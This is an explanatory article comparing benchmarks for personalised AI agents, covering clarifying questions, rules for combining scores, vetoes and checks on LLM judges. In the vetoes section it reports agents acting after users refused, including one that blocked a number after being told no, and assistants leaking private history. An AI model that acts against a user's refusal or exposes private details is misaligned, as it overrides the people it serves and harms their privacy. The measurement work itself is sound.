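| Task | Ask-only details | The agent's questions | Details obtained | Requests |
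|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book Jordan's usual restaurant | Time, party size | "Which restaurant, and what time?" "Sorry, what time?" | 1 | 3 |
| Order Ben's dinner | Number of portions | "How many portions?" | 1 | 1 |
| Order Ana's dinner | None | "Which app should I use?" | 0 | 1 |

The agent obtained two of the three ask-only details, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. It made five requests in total, so precision is 2/5, or 40%. Precision fell because the agent asked about the restaurant and the app, which it could have inferred, and asked for the time twice. Recall fell because it never asked how many people were coming.

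Precision is easy to misread on its own because an agent can score well by asking very few questions. Ning and colleagues' percentages all fit a total of 113 ask-only details, so readers can calculate the counts behind them.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | Details obtained | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 65.8% | 50 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 29 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.7% | 60.4% | 29 | 48 |
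| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.9% | 77.1% | 27 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 70.6% | 24 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9% | 75.0% | 18 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.6% | 70.6% | 12 | 17 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had higher precision than Claude Opus 5, but it missed 101 of the 113 details. An agent that asked only one question in the entire benchmark would have perfect precision if that question was good.

The scores also treat all unnecessary requests alike. Asking Jordan to confirm an expensive flight counts the same as asking which grocery app to open, though most people would welcome the first question.

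The agents generally worded their messages well. Ning and colleagues checked whether each message was specific, whether the user could answer it and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. Every agent's average quality score was at least 93.9%. The most common fault was failing to mention options visible on the screen, such as which colours were in stock.

### Getting agents to ask more

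Because the agents asked so little, Ning and colleagues tried adding a separate step before the task. The agent read the instruction and the history, listed the details it couldn't determine from them, and asked about those details. It could still ask questions during the task.

| | Sonnet 5, normal | Sonnet 5, with early questions | Qwen3.8-27B, normal | Qwen3.8-27B, with early questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
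| Success rate | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Inferable details | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |

This is a large improvement for such a simple change. With the early questions, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded more often than Claude Opus 5 did without them. Agents can evidently identify most of the missing details if something prompts them to look.

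The burden on the user is clearer from the counts. Claude Sonnet 5's requests rose from 48 to 226, and its useful requests from 29 to 96. It made 111 more unnecessary requests and completed 19 more tasks, or about six unnecessary requests per extra task completed. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figure was about three. Users might accept six extra questions to avoid a flight on the wrong day, but probably not to get the right noodles.

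Asking more questions also has limited benefit. Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85% of the ask-only details in the second condition but still failed 46% of the tasks. Its score on inferable details barely changed, so many of the remaining failures probably come from misreading the history.

In a separate comparison, Ning and colleagues gave the agents no history of Jordan, selections of the events most similar to the instruction, or the full log. Qwen3.8-27B's score on inferable details rose from 35% with no history to 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and was no higher with the full log. A designer could therefore test this kind of inference without giving the agent thousands of events, at least when a simple search can find the relevant ones.

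More history did not help with ask-only details. Precision rose as agents stopped asking about things they could look up, but Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. It asked about 14 fewer of the details it needed to ask about. A rich history may make a guess look better supported than it is. Another possible explanation is that an agent with no history asks about nearly everything, and some of those questions happen to be necessary. If a benchmark rewarded agents only for asking fewer questions, the agent would score better with more history despite missing more of the necessary ones.

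### Making the questions part of success

In iPrefBench, an agent can succeed without asking any questions if the result is right. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) makes success depend on the agent's questions too. Its 516 tasks use nine simulated apps, including shopping, music and email, which the agent operates through software functions.

Each task started with complete instructions and was then changed so that the agent would need the user. Some tasks are missing a detail. Others make an impossible request, for instance by giving an email address that doesn't exist. A third kind requires the agent to get the user's approval under certain conditions before going ahead. Another 210 tasks combine two or three of these changes.

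Because Chen and colleagues made the changes themselves, they know exactly what the agent has to ask. They store the required questions and their answers as pairs for the simulated user, which reports the pair that each of the agent's questions matches. Software then checks that the final database contains all the expected changes and no others, and that the agent asked every required question.

An agent doesn't fail for asking too many questions. The reason given is that a task may have several valid solutions, so a question outside the list can still be reasonable, and nobody could list every reasonable question in advance. In one shopping task, the situation that would require the user's approval never arises. If an agent asks for approval anyway, the simulated user says it didn't need to, but the agent can still pass.

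This objection is fair against making precision a condition of success, but weaker against reporting precision separately, which both benchmarks do. There are also better grounds for counting a question as unnecessary in iPrefBench, because its agents can read a history that contains the answer, while agents in AppWorld-UL have no such history.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best in AppWorld-UL, with a success rate of 48.6% overall and 35.7% on the combined tasks. Its recall was 69.4% and its precision 59.9%.

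Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to check the benchmark. With the normal simulated user, it succeeded on 41.8% of tasks. When given all the answers at the start, it succeeded on 78.1%, so a large part of the difficulty lies in finding out what to ask. When the simulated user refused to answer anything, GPT-5.5 still reached the right final state in 12.8% of all tasks and 24.5% of the tasks with a missing detail.

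Some of those details have few possible values. In one task, the user wants to attach a workout note to an email and has two, so an agent that picks one at random will be right half the time. Any designer with a simulated user can repeat this check by making the simulated user refuse to answer questions, and can then revise the tasks that agents still pass.

### Expected outcomes without expected questions

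*VitaBench 2.0* also includes tasks that require the agent to find missing information. It covers 56 invented users and 819 tasks involving deliveries, local services and travel. Each user makes 10 to 20 requests in sequence, and their preferences can change between requests.

In one example, a user has said that they can drink strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. They then ask for a coffee to keep them alert in a meeting on the 26th. The agent has the rule but not the meeting time, so it should ask for the time. The expected outcomes are that the order is a coffee, that it is low in caffeine and that it is delivered to the user's workplace.

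An agent that never asked the question but happened to choose low-caffeine coffee would meet all three expected outcomes. *VitaBench 2.0* describes scoring the trace as a way to capture clarification, but it tells the judge to base every verdict on the listed outcomes. Unless a task also lists asking the question as an outcome, asking can only raise the score indirectly, by leading the agent to the right coffee.

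The simulated user affects what these scores mean. The table compares what happens when an agent asks for something it should have worked out for itself.

| Benchmark | The simulated user's reply | Effect on the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench | Gives the answer from the hidden profile | The result can improve, but precision falls |
| AppWorld-UL | Tells the agent to find out or decide for itself | Precision falls, but success doesn't depend on it |
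| VitaBench 2.0 | Gives a vague answer, such as "you decide" | No direct effect |

In iPrefBench, an agent could get every choice right by asking Jordan about each one, so the success rate needs to be reported alongside a precision score. *VitaBench 2.0* prevents this by not telling the simulated user the preferences. This makes the conversation less natural, since real people can usually say whether they like spicy food. It also makes the simulated user's approval poor evidence of a good choice, because the simulated user accepts any recommendation that fits the explicit request, even one that conflicts with the preferences in the history.

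The results are consistent with iPrefBench's. Claude models averaged 46.0 on tasks that depended on preferences in the history and 27.4 on tasks that also required the agent to find missing information. DeepSeek models averaged 44.1 and 27.8. The two groups contain different tasks, and the agent can sometimes find the missing information in the apps, so the gap doesn't measure only willingness to ask. iPrefBench's labels allow a closer comparison because one task can contain both kinds of detail.

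*VitaBench 2.0* sorts each task's requirements into those the agent can read in the request and those that depend on the user's preferences, then adds tempting products that satisfy only the first group. Its main results don't make a similar distinction between completion and personalisation. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts with the full history. The same sorting could show how many of the failures came from choosing one of those products.

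### What a correct result can hide

Lucky guesses probably affect iPrefBench too, even though its designers tried to choose values that agents wouldn't guess. Kimi K3 obtained only 18 ask-only details by asking. Even if each had been the only ask-only detail in its task, they would explain an ask-only score of just 18/76, or 23.7%, but Kimi K3 scored 39.3%. Apart from any marking errors, the rest must have come from guesses or defaults that happened to be right.

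Whether it matters that the agent guessed instead of asking depends on what the score is for. Jordan gets the right table either way. But a guess that works tonight may not work next time, so a designer who wants to predict how the agent will behave should require it to ask the question as well as get the right result.

An agent can also be right without noticing that it had a choice. When Jordan asked for a table at a Japanese restaurant, one agent left the party size at the app's default of two and took the first free slot, at 7:00. Jordan wanted a table for three at 7:30, so the run failed both criteria. If Jordan had wanted a table for two at 7:00, the same run would have met both.

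An agent can also do harm on the way to a good result. Suppose Ben's agent sends his order to an old address, cancels it, pays a fee and then orders again correctly. The agent would pass if the criteria covered only whether a mild dish is on its way to his flat. AppWorld-UL's check for unexpected changes would detect the cancelled order if it stayed in the database. It wouldn't detect a change the agent had completely undone, or that the agent had read private messages it had no reason to open.

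The last gap is that scoring the result misses preferences about the steps the agent takes. If Ben wants to see everything nearby before choosing, ordering the correct noodles doesn't show that the agent did as he wanted. A designer can check this without scoring every step. iPrefBench's judge already receives every screenshot and action, so the designer would only need to add one personalisation criterion, that the agent applied a distance limit before it selected the restaurant.

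## Combining mandatory requirements and preferences into one score

A run produces one set of results for completion criteria and another for personalisation criteria. People who rank agents, train them or decide whether to trust them usually want a single number. The rule for combining the results determines how far meeting the user's preferences can make up for failing to do the task.

### Two dinners under four rules

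Suppose Ben's task has two mandatory criteria: the agent must put a meal in the basket and place the order. Ben also has three preferences: a mild dish, a nearby restaurant and two portions. In run A, the agent orders a mild dish from a nearby restaurant, but only one portion. In run B, it fills the basket with a meal that meets all three preferences but doesn't place the order.

| Rule | How it works | Run A | Run B |
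|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The share of all five criteria that the run meets | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum | Here, half for the mandatory share and half for the preference share | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gate | The preference share, or zero if the run misses a mandatory criterion | 0.67 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if the run meets all five criteria, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average can't tell the runs apart, although Ben gets dinner in only one of them. A weighted sum can, but the result depends on the weight. If w is the weight on the mandatory share, the scores are

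A = w + (1 − w) × 2/3

B = w/2 + (1 − w)

The two runs score the same at w = 0.4. The plain average also uses this weight, because two of the five criteria are mandatory. At w = 0.2, run B wins by 0.90 to 0.73. Raising w favours run A, but run B scores at least 0.5 at any w, even though its agent never orders anything.

The gate gives run B a score of zero, which matches the outcome for Ben, who received nothing. But an agent that never opened the app would also score zero, and someone trying to improve the agent would want to know which of the two had happened.

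All-or-nothing scoring, which iPrefBench uses for its success rate, gets stricter as the number of criteria grows. If an agent meets each criterion 90% of the time and the criteria are independent, it passes 59% of tasks with five criteria and 31% of tasks with 11. Success rates are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of criteria, even when the agents are equally good at meeting each criterion.

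### Hard and soft goals in automated planning

Researchers in automated planning dealt with a similar problem 20 years ago. A planning program receives a starting situation and some goals, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves them. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended the standard language for writing such problems to express two kinds of goal. Every valid plan must achieve the strong goals, often called hard goals. A plan may miss a soft goal, but it then receives a penalty that the user has set. The fifth International Planning Competition used the new language to compare planning programs.

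Among valid plans, the best is the one with the lowest total penalty. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, three preferences carry penalties of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that misses the first and last has a total penalty of 11, and a plan that misses the last two has a total of 6, so the second plan is better. Under this scheme, run B would be an invalid plan for Ben's dinner rather than a valid plan with a high penalty.

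Gerevini and Long's scheme is a gate followed by a weighted sum, and some of the difficulties they describe apply directly to personalised agents. One is giving a preference absolute priority over time. The penalty for missing the preference has to exceed any possible saving in time, and the designer may not know how large that saving could be. Gerevini and Long solve this by rescaling time to a fixed range. If T is the length of the plan and is greater than 1, then 1 − 1/T always lies between 0 and 1. So a penalty of 1 for missing the preference outweighs any difference in time, and time only decides between plans that do equally well on the preference.

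Another difficulty is deciding whether to count a shared preference once for the group or once per person. Suppose several tourists should each visit Paris. A single preference for the whole group penalises the plan once, however many tourists miss out, while one preference per tourist penalises it for each person who does. The same choice arises when Ben orders for three friends who all want mild food. With one criterion for the group, one hot dish lowers the score as much as three. With a criterion for each friend, spice has three times the weight of the restaurant's distance in a plain average, whether or not Ben cares three times as much about it.

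PDDL3 can also express preferences about how a plan reaches its goal. It has an operator for requiring one condition to hold before another, which would cover Ben's wish that the agent apply a distance limit before picking a restaurant. But its first version recorded only whether a plan satisfied a preference, so a restaurant 50 metres too far away would have been penalised as much as one across the city.

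### ACCORD's gate

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that shop and book travel for a simulated user, applies a gate and allows partial satisfaction. It has 100 scenarios in each domain. The shopping agent searches a catalogue of about 1.2 million products. The travel agent makes two to four bookings, each from about 14 options. The central formula is

outcome score = 1[goal met] × (1/n) × Σ r(pᵢ)

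where n is the number of preferences and r(pᵢ), between 0 and 1, is how well the result satisfies preference pᵢ. The first term is 1 if the agent achieved the goal and 0 if not. A separate task score multiplies the outcome score by 1 if the agent finished in time and by 0 if it didn't.

Multiplying the outcome score by the completion rate can turn an apparent improvement into a decline. The researchers tried a prompt that made agents state at every step whether they were unsure of the user's preferences and, if so, ask a question. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's average outcome score on the shopping tasks it finished rose from 0.64 to 0.70. But it finished only 56% of the tasks instead of 72%, so its task score fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

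The gate covers very little. In one scenario, a user with a lactose intolerance and a gluten sensitivity wants a protein powder. The gate checks only the goal, which is to buy protein powder. Being dairy-free is one of six preferences, alongside flavour, size, budget and two others. By the formula, a powder that contains milk but is otherwise perfect scores 5/6, or 0.83. *ACCORD* calls such preferences "hard", but missing one loses only the credit for that preference, whereas in planning a hard constraint must be met. A designer who copies the formula has to move medical needs from the average into the gate.

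For travel, the formula as printed does not test whether the goal was met. It averages the preference scores within each booking and then averages the bookings. If a trip has one hotel with two preferences and one flight with eight, each hotel preference is worth 0.25 of the final score and each flight preference about 0.06. Each hotel preference therefore counts four times as much as each flight preference, although there is no evidence in the scenario that the user cares four times as much about it.

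### Four kinds of preference

*ACCORD* is distinctive because it builds in four ways a preference can behave during a conversation. The table adapts them to Ben's dinner.

| Kind | Ben's version | What the agent has to do | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | He wants a mild dish but hasn't said so | Ask | 1 if met, 0 if not |
| Soft | He would like a nearby restaurant but is flexible | Meet it, or find out that he is flexible | 1 if met, part of a mark if not |
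| Unachievable | He wants noodle soup, which has sold out | Tell him, and learn that he would take dumplings | 1 for the dumplings |
| Triggered | He learns that one restaurant uses returnable boxes and realises he wants them | Mention the boxes | 1 if met, 0 if not |

The fallback earns full credit because it is the best result available. The travel scenarios include a decoy that satisfies every preference except the fallback, to stop agents from reaching the fallback by luck.

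The next table gives the average credit for each kind with the standard prompt. The ranges cover five models from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may do better.

| Kind | Share of shopping preferences | Shopping credit | Share of travel preferences | Travel credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 57% | 0.71–0.80 | 44% | 0.66–0.88 |
| Soft | 15% | 0.87–0.93 | 20% | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 20% | 0.61–0.82 | 20% | 0.42–0.61 |
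| Triggered | 7% | 0.09–0.23 | 16% | 0.38–0.66 |

Triggered preferences were clearly the hardest in shopping, although the 100 scenarios contain only about 35 of them. In travel, three of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest overall, scored lower on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones, so the paper's figures don't support its claim that triggered preferences were the hardest there too. Scores on triggered preferences were also lower partly because the simulated user sometimes failed to reveal a preference when it should have.

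The overall average shows little of this weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 0.23 on triggered preferences in shopping, but full credit on all of them would have raised its overall average by only about 0.06, because so few preferences are of this kind. The researchers set that share when they wrote the scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often people change their minds while shopping.

It is also debatable whether an agent should lose marks for a preference the user never formed. If nobody tells Ben about the returnable boxes, he is content with his dinner without them. *ACCORD* still gives the agent zero for that preference, on the view that Ben would have wanted the boxes had he known about them. This is reasonable when the information is important, such as a fee for changing a flight. It is less convincing for minor product options, because an agent that mentioned every feature that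 might interest the user would be tiresome.

The strictest measure, the perfect outcome rate, is the share of scenarios in which the agent gets full credit on everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved this in 25.7% of shopping scenarios and 21.0% of travel scenarios, with task scores of 0.71 and 0.81. Travel scenarios have an average of 11.25 preferences, compared with 4.89 for shopping. If the agent had met each travel preference independently 81% of the time, it would have met all of them in only about 9% of scenarios. The actual rate is higher because one choice can meet several preferences. For example, an agent that finds the one fully matching flight meets every flight preference at once.

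The perfect outcome rate also treats preferences as mandatory requirements. If Ben prefers a nearby restaurant but would accept a more distant one, the run can't be perfect if the agent picks the more distant one.

### Where partial credit comes from

In the travel scenarios, missing a soft preference still earns between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers created these soft preferences by picking some of the hard preferences at random and giving each a value in that range. In a shopping example, a protein powder that isn't GMO-free scores 4 out of 10, and in a travel example, a room without a king-size bed scores 7 out of 10. The users are invented, so the researchers could not ask them whether these values were accurate.

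The agent can't discover the numbers either. The simulated user says it is flexible only after the agent reports a difficulty, and never gives a figure. If an agent had to give up one of two soft preferences, one worth 0.3 when missed and the other 0.7, it could choose the one that loses less credit only by luck or from a hint in the user's wording. The travel scenarios don't force that choice, because every pool of options contains one that satisfies everything the user will settle for. Partial credit there mostly reduces the penalty for not finding that option.

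Soft preferences look like the easiest kind largely because agents earn marks for missing them, so their high scores are misleading. If a missed soft preference earns 0.5 on average, the middle of the range, GPT-4.1's credit of 0.78 in travel means that it satisfied about 56% of soft preferences, compared with 72% of hard ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures are 86% and 88%.

The arbitrary values have little effect on the ranking. On the same assumption, changing the credit for every missed soft preference in travel to 0.3 or 0.7 moves each model's overall score by less than 0.02 and leaves the order of the five unchanged. Any designer who has to invent such values can run this check. The values would probably matter more in a benchmark where most preferences were soft.

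With real users, a designer could get better values than random numbers. They could ask Ben to rate several dinners that differ in one respect, or look for times when he gave up one thing for another. If he often passes over a nearer restaurant to save three pounds, distance can't matter much to him. Ratings are easier to collect than evidence of such choices but harder to compare, since one person's 7 may be another's 9.

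### KnowU-Bench's weighted sum

In KnowU-Bench, Chen and colleagues use a weighted sum instead of a gate. The benchmark has 192 tasks of three types. In the 42 general tasks, the instruction states every detail. In the 86 personalised tasks, the agent has to find the missing details in the log or ask for them. In the 64 proactive tasks, there is no request, and the agent uses the log, the time, the place and the state of the phone to decide whether to act, ask permission or do nothing. The main results are based on logs with about 25% extra entries as noise, such as adverts and accidental taps.

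The benchmark's fixed rules and its LLM judge each produce a score. In one task, a 19-year-old student asks the agent to get some money from his mother. The judge gives 1 for a text in his slangy, emoji-filled style, 0.5 for one that is noticeably off, and 0 for a formal message or a phone call. The task's score is

S = λ × S_rule + (1 − λ) × S_LLM

with λ = 1 for tasks that rules can settle completely and λ = 0 for tasks that only the judge can score.

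For personalised tasks in which only some requirements depend on preference, Chen and colleagues' explanation contradicts their formula. They set λ in proportion to the share of requirements that depend on preference, and say that this gives the judge more weight in more personalised tasks. But λ is the weight on the rules, so raising it gives the judge less weight. Suppose three quarters of a task's requirements depend on preference, the rules give 1 and the judge gives 0.5. The run scores 0.88 with λ = 0.75, which follows the paper's text, and 0.63 with λ = 0.25, which is presumably what Chen and colleagues meant. Neither the paper nor their project page resolves the contradiction, so anyone comparing a new agent with the published averages should take the weights from the evaluation code.

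The published success rates are much less exposed to this problem because a task counts as a success only if S is above 0.99, which makes the scoring all-or-nothing again. When a task gets full marks on the rules, the judge's score must still be above 0.96 at λ = 0.75 and above about 0.987 at λ = 0.25.

The two measures can lead to quite different assessments of the same agents. Chen and colleagues split the personalised tasks into an easier and a harder half, and the percentages are consistent with 43 tasks in each. On the harder half, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.75 and succeeded on 20.9% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.80 and succeeded on 44.2%. The last column below can be calculated from the other two if each success counts as 1.

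| Agent and tasks | Average score | Successes out of 43 | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, easier | 0.78 | 15 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, easier | 0.78 | 19 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, harder | 0.75 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, harder | 0.80 | 19 | 0.64 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got more tasks entirely right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures were slightly nearer misses. Which agent is better for Ben depends on what a near miss involves. He may not notice a text with too few emojis, but a good lunch ordered for the wrong address is no use to him, even if the agent scores 0.68.

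Combining the three groups of tasks into one success rate also distorts the results. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 33.3% of all tasks and the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 27.1%. But the smaller model succeeded on only four of the 86 personalised tasks, while the larger one succeeded on 17. The smaller model had the higher overall rate because 42 of its 64 successes were on proactive tasks, where doing nothing is sometimes the correct answer. A reader who chose a personalised assistant by the overall rate would pick the model that did worse on personalised tasks.

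Chen and colleagues also combine results with the burden on the user by dividing each task's score by the number of questions the agent asked. The divisor is never less than 1, so the first question doesn't lower the score. An agent that asks two questions and gets everything right earns 0.5, the same as an agent that asks nothing and gets half of it right. This is too harsh when both questions were necessary. If Ben's agent needs to know the number of portions and the delivery time, it can avoid the penalty only by asking for both in one message.

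### Requirements that nothing should offset

The instruction to the simulated user in KnowU-Bench's lunch task ranks the researcher's priorities: avoiding food he is allergic to or dislikes, then a sensible price, then his favourite app and payment method. Under this ranking, a low price and a well-chosen app can't make up for peanuts in the lunch, whereas in a weighted sum they can, unless the designer makes the weight on peanuts large enough. Gerevini and Long described this difficulty.

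Some requirements should therefore be vetoes that reduce the score to zero, instead of terms in the sum. The clearest case is a user's refusal. In one of Chen and colleagues' proactive tasks, a message arrives from someone who says he is Bob and has a new number. The agent asks the user whether to do anything about it, and the user says no. The agent then decides the message is spam and blocks the number.

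Suppose Ana's agent asks her to approve a dinner order, she refuses, and it pays anyway. If the dinner meets all five of her other criteria, a plain average of the six scores is 0.83. The run should still fail, however well the agent personalised the rest of the order. Ana would be angrier about this run than about one that got the noodles wrong, because she had already refused the order.

KnowU-Bench's rules check for unsafe actions after the user refuses. In a task scored only by rules, a violation can reduce the score to zero. In a task scored by both rules and a judge, the agent would still receive the judge's share of the score. Only the 0.99 threshold would prevent a pass, and the average score would include some credit for ignoring the user. For a violation to act as a veto, it must reduce the whole score to zero, including the judge's share.

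Chen and colleagues also report how often each agent stopped after a user refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had the best rate, 83.3%, but even it continued after about one in six refusals. These rates should be compared cautiously because a user can refuse only an agent that asks. Agents that ask at different moments face different refusals, and one that always acts without asking may face none.

Privacy is the other obvious candidate for a veto. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, test assistants that can draw on a person's social media, chatbot conversations and calendar. They built 200 synthetic users from more than a million anonymised records of real activity on social media. Four of their general checks earn a graded score: whether the assistant uses relevant preferences, whether it personalises by the right amount, whether it handles the social setting well and whether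 it writes in the user's voice. Four others are hard checks, and Jiang and colleagues treat a violation as a hard failure wherever the check applies:

- raising a topic that the user has rejected
- revealing private information without a clear need
- relying on a preference that has expired or changed
- making the personalisation creepily explicit, for example by announcing "I know you like X"

These checks catch a fault that an ordinary personalisation criterion would miss, because the assistant may be using a true fact about the user. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that mentions a user's past interest in facial surgery when recommending a hotel. A criterion that rewards an assistant for using what it knows about the user could even give that answer a higher score.

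Their results show that an average can conceal such failures. One task pairs a general question with a sensitive event in the user's history, such as a breakup or an operation, that the answer shouldn't mention. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of cases when it read the full history, but in only 6.5% when it read a short summary it had written itself. Its overall benchmark score was 47.7% with the full history and 51.5% with the summary, which makes the two set-ups look nearly equivalent.

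The four hard checks don't seem equally serious. Telling a friend about someone's miscarriage does lasting harm, while saying "I know you like hiking" is just awkward. Acting on an outdated preference may be no worse than any other wrong choice. If Ben's agent orders the noodles he liked last spring, the lost personalisation mark already accounts for the mistake. A designer should keep vetoes for harms that the user wouldn't accept in exchange for better personalisation.

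Each veto also adds a chance of failing a good run by mistake. If four vetoes each misfire independently on 3% of clean runs, about 11% of clean runs (1 − 0.97⁴) will wrongly score zero. Software can apply a veto reliably when the facts are in the record, as with a payment after a refusal. Deciding whether private information was "clearly needed" takes judgement, so a person should review those zeros where possible.

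Vetoes can also favour an agent that does nothing, as ToolSandbox's forbidden events did. Staying silent is often right, but it doesn't help a user who needs a warning. In PersonaMem-v3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 89.4% on tasks where the assistant was supposed to stay silent, but 10.4% on tasks where it had to decide whether to warn the user about a possible mistake, such as booking a train to the wrong city.

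### Which rule suits which use

All-or-nothing scoring suits deciding whether an agent can work without supervision. Ben won't be checking the basket, so the score should measure how often the whole order is right. The checklist should contain only checks where failing would make the order wrong for him, and a soft preference should pass whenever he would accept the result.

The gate is more informative for comparing agents during development because it separates a nearly perfect dinner from a barely acceptable one. It works badly for training a weak agent because, if almost every run fails a mandatory criterion, almost every score is zero and the agent gets no signal that it is improving. At that stage, a trainer can give partial credit for mandatory steps, as long as nobody presents the resulting score as a measure of how well the agent serves its user.

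Weighted sums make sense for preferences that the user would trade against each other, with weights that come from the user. If the user can rank their preferences but not put numbers on them, a designer can compare two runs on the most important preference first and use the next one only to break a tie. The plain average needs the most caution because aspects of the task with more criteria on the list count for more, whether or not they matter more to the user. It is adequate for a group of similar criteria, such as the details of one booking.

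These rules can also work together. Let V be 0 if the run triggers a veto and 1 otherwise, and let M be 1 if it meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. With a weight wᵢ for each preference and credit rᵢ between 0 and 1,

score = V × M × Σwᵢrᵢ / Σwᵢ

Suppose Ben says mild food matters three times as much to him as either distance or the number of portions. Run A, with its missing portion, scores 4/5, or 0.8. A hot dish from the right place in the right quantity scores 2/5, or 0.4. Run B scores zero because the agent never ordered. A perfect dinner also scores zero if the agent paid for it after Ben had said no. These zeros have different causes, so the designer should publish the failure rates for V and M next to the average score.

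## Checking the automatic judge and the simulated user

All the rules for combining scores use the judge's verdicts without checking them. If an LLM judge wrongly decides that Ben's noodles were mild, the mistake affects the average, the gate or the veto. A simulated user can also distort the score by telling the agent that Ben wants two portions when the correct number in the task's facts is three. Designers therefore compare samples of the judge's and the simulated user's output with human judgement.

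### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and a human annotator agree. It can be high even for a useless judge. If the annotator passes 90 of 100 criteria, a judge that passes everything without checking the runs has 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each marker passes a criterion,

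κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is what the judge that passes everything would get.

Agents usually meet more completion criteria than personalisation criteria, so kappa can differ between the two types even when raw agreement is the same, for example when the judge and the annotator agree on 94 out of 100 criteria of each type.

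| Criteria | Each marker passes | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 90% | 94% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% | 0.67 |
| Personalisation | 60% | 94% | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% | 0.88 |

The judge made six mistakes in each set, but kappa is lower for completion because that sample contains few failures. The sample therefore gives less evidence that the judge can recognise a failure. Song and colleagues used a different correction for chance agreement, Gwet's AC1, when they checked the quality of IBA-Bench's tasks, because it is less distorted when most labels are the same. Readers also need the raw agreement and the pass rates, whichever correction a benchmark uses.

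### Why preferences are harder to judge

A completion criterion usually concerns something visible, such as an order confirmation. But judging whether a lunch was "light" requires information about this user's preference for a light lunch and a decision about whether a bowl of ramen counts as one.

Nie and colleagues checked PSPA-Bench's judge on 100 traces of shopping, dining, navigation and travel tasks. Three annotators practised on 20 other traces, marked each step separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two markers) of 0.87. The judge matched their verdicts on 94% of fixed steps and 91% of flexible ones, with Cohen's kappas of 0.88 and 0.83.

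Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to preferences requiring subtler judgement, but the evidence for this is weak. A dining route has six or seven steps, so 100 traces might contain about 650 steps, and a three-point gap in a sample that size could easily be chance. Also, the annotators worked from the trace, the checklist and written guidelines, and the published dining checklist doesn't contain the user's preferences. The 91% may therefore show that the judge can tell whether the agent selected a restaurant, but not whether it selected one that Ben would like.

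The judge marked slightly too many flexible steps as complete. The annotators rejected 10% of the flexible steps it marked complete, and it failed to mark 7% of the flexible steps they accepted. Together with the 91% accuracy, these figures imply that it marked as complete roughly 11% of the flexible steps that agents hadn't completed.

If such errors affect every agent equally, they shrink the gaps between agents but leave the ranking alone. Let f be the share of incomplete steps that the judge wrongly passes and g the share of complete steps that it wrongly fails. An agent that really completes a share p of its steps scores

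p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

so the measured gap between two agents is (1 − f − g) times the true gap. With f = 0.11 and g = 0.07, a true gap of 10 points appears as about 8.

### When the checklist is wrong

Nie and colleagues found that 42% of the disagreements came from partly completed steps, 31% from valid routes missing from the checklist, and 27% from changes on the screen between screenshots.

When Ben's agent filters by distance without entering a type of food, a judge that fails the run has applied the checklist as written, but the checklist is wrong because it omits this valid route. A more accurate judge would repeat the error more reliably, and a second judge with the same checklist would probably confirm it.

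A missing route can also change the ranking, because only the agents that take it lose marks.

Some of the disagreements about partly completed steps may have the same cause. One step in the dining checklist is to set filters "such as price, distance, etc." If Ben's agent sets a price limit but no distance limit, two careful markers could reasonably disagree about whether the step is complete, because the wording is unclear.

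### The checks on iPrefBench and KnowU-Bench

Ning and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge for iPrefBench. Two annotators marked 50 runs each, and Gemini 3.7 Flash then marked all the runs in the main results as a second judge.

| What they compared | Agreement with annotators | Kappa | Agreement with second judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual criteria | 95.7% | 0.89 | 95.9% | 0.91 |
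| Success on the whole task | 97.0% | 0.94 | 96.4% | 0.92 |
| Which ask-only details the agent asked about | 95.2% | 0.90 | 99.1% | 0.98 |
| Number of unnecessary requests | 93.9% | 0.82 | 98.6% | 0.90 |

These are strong results. Agreement is higher for whole tasks than for individual criteria because a task that fails one criterion still fails even if the judge misjudges another.

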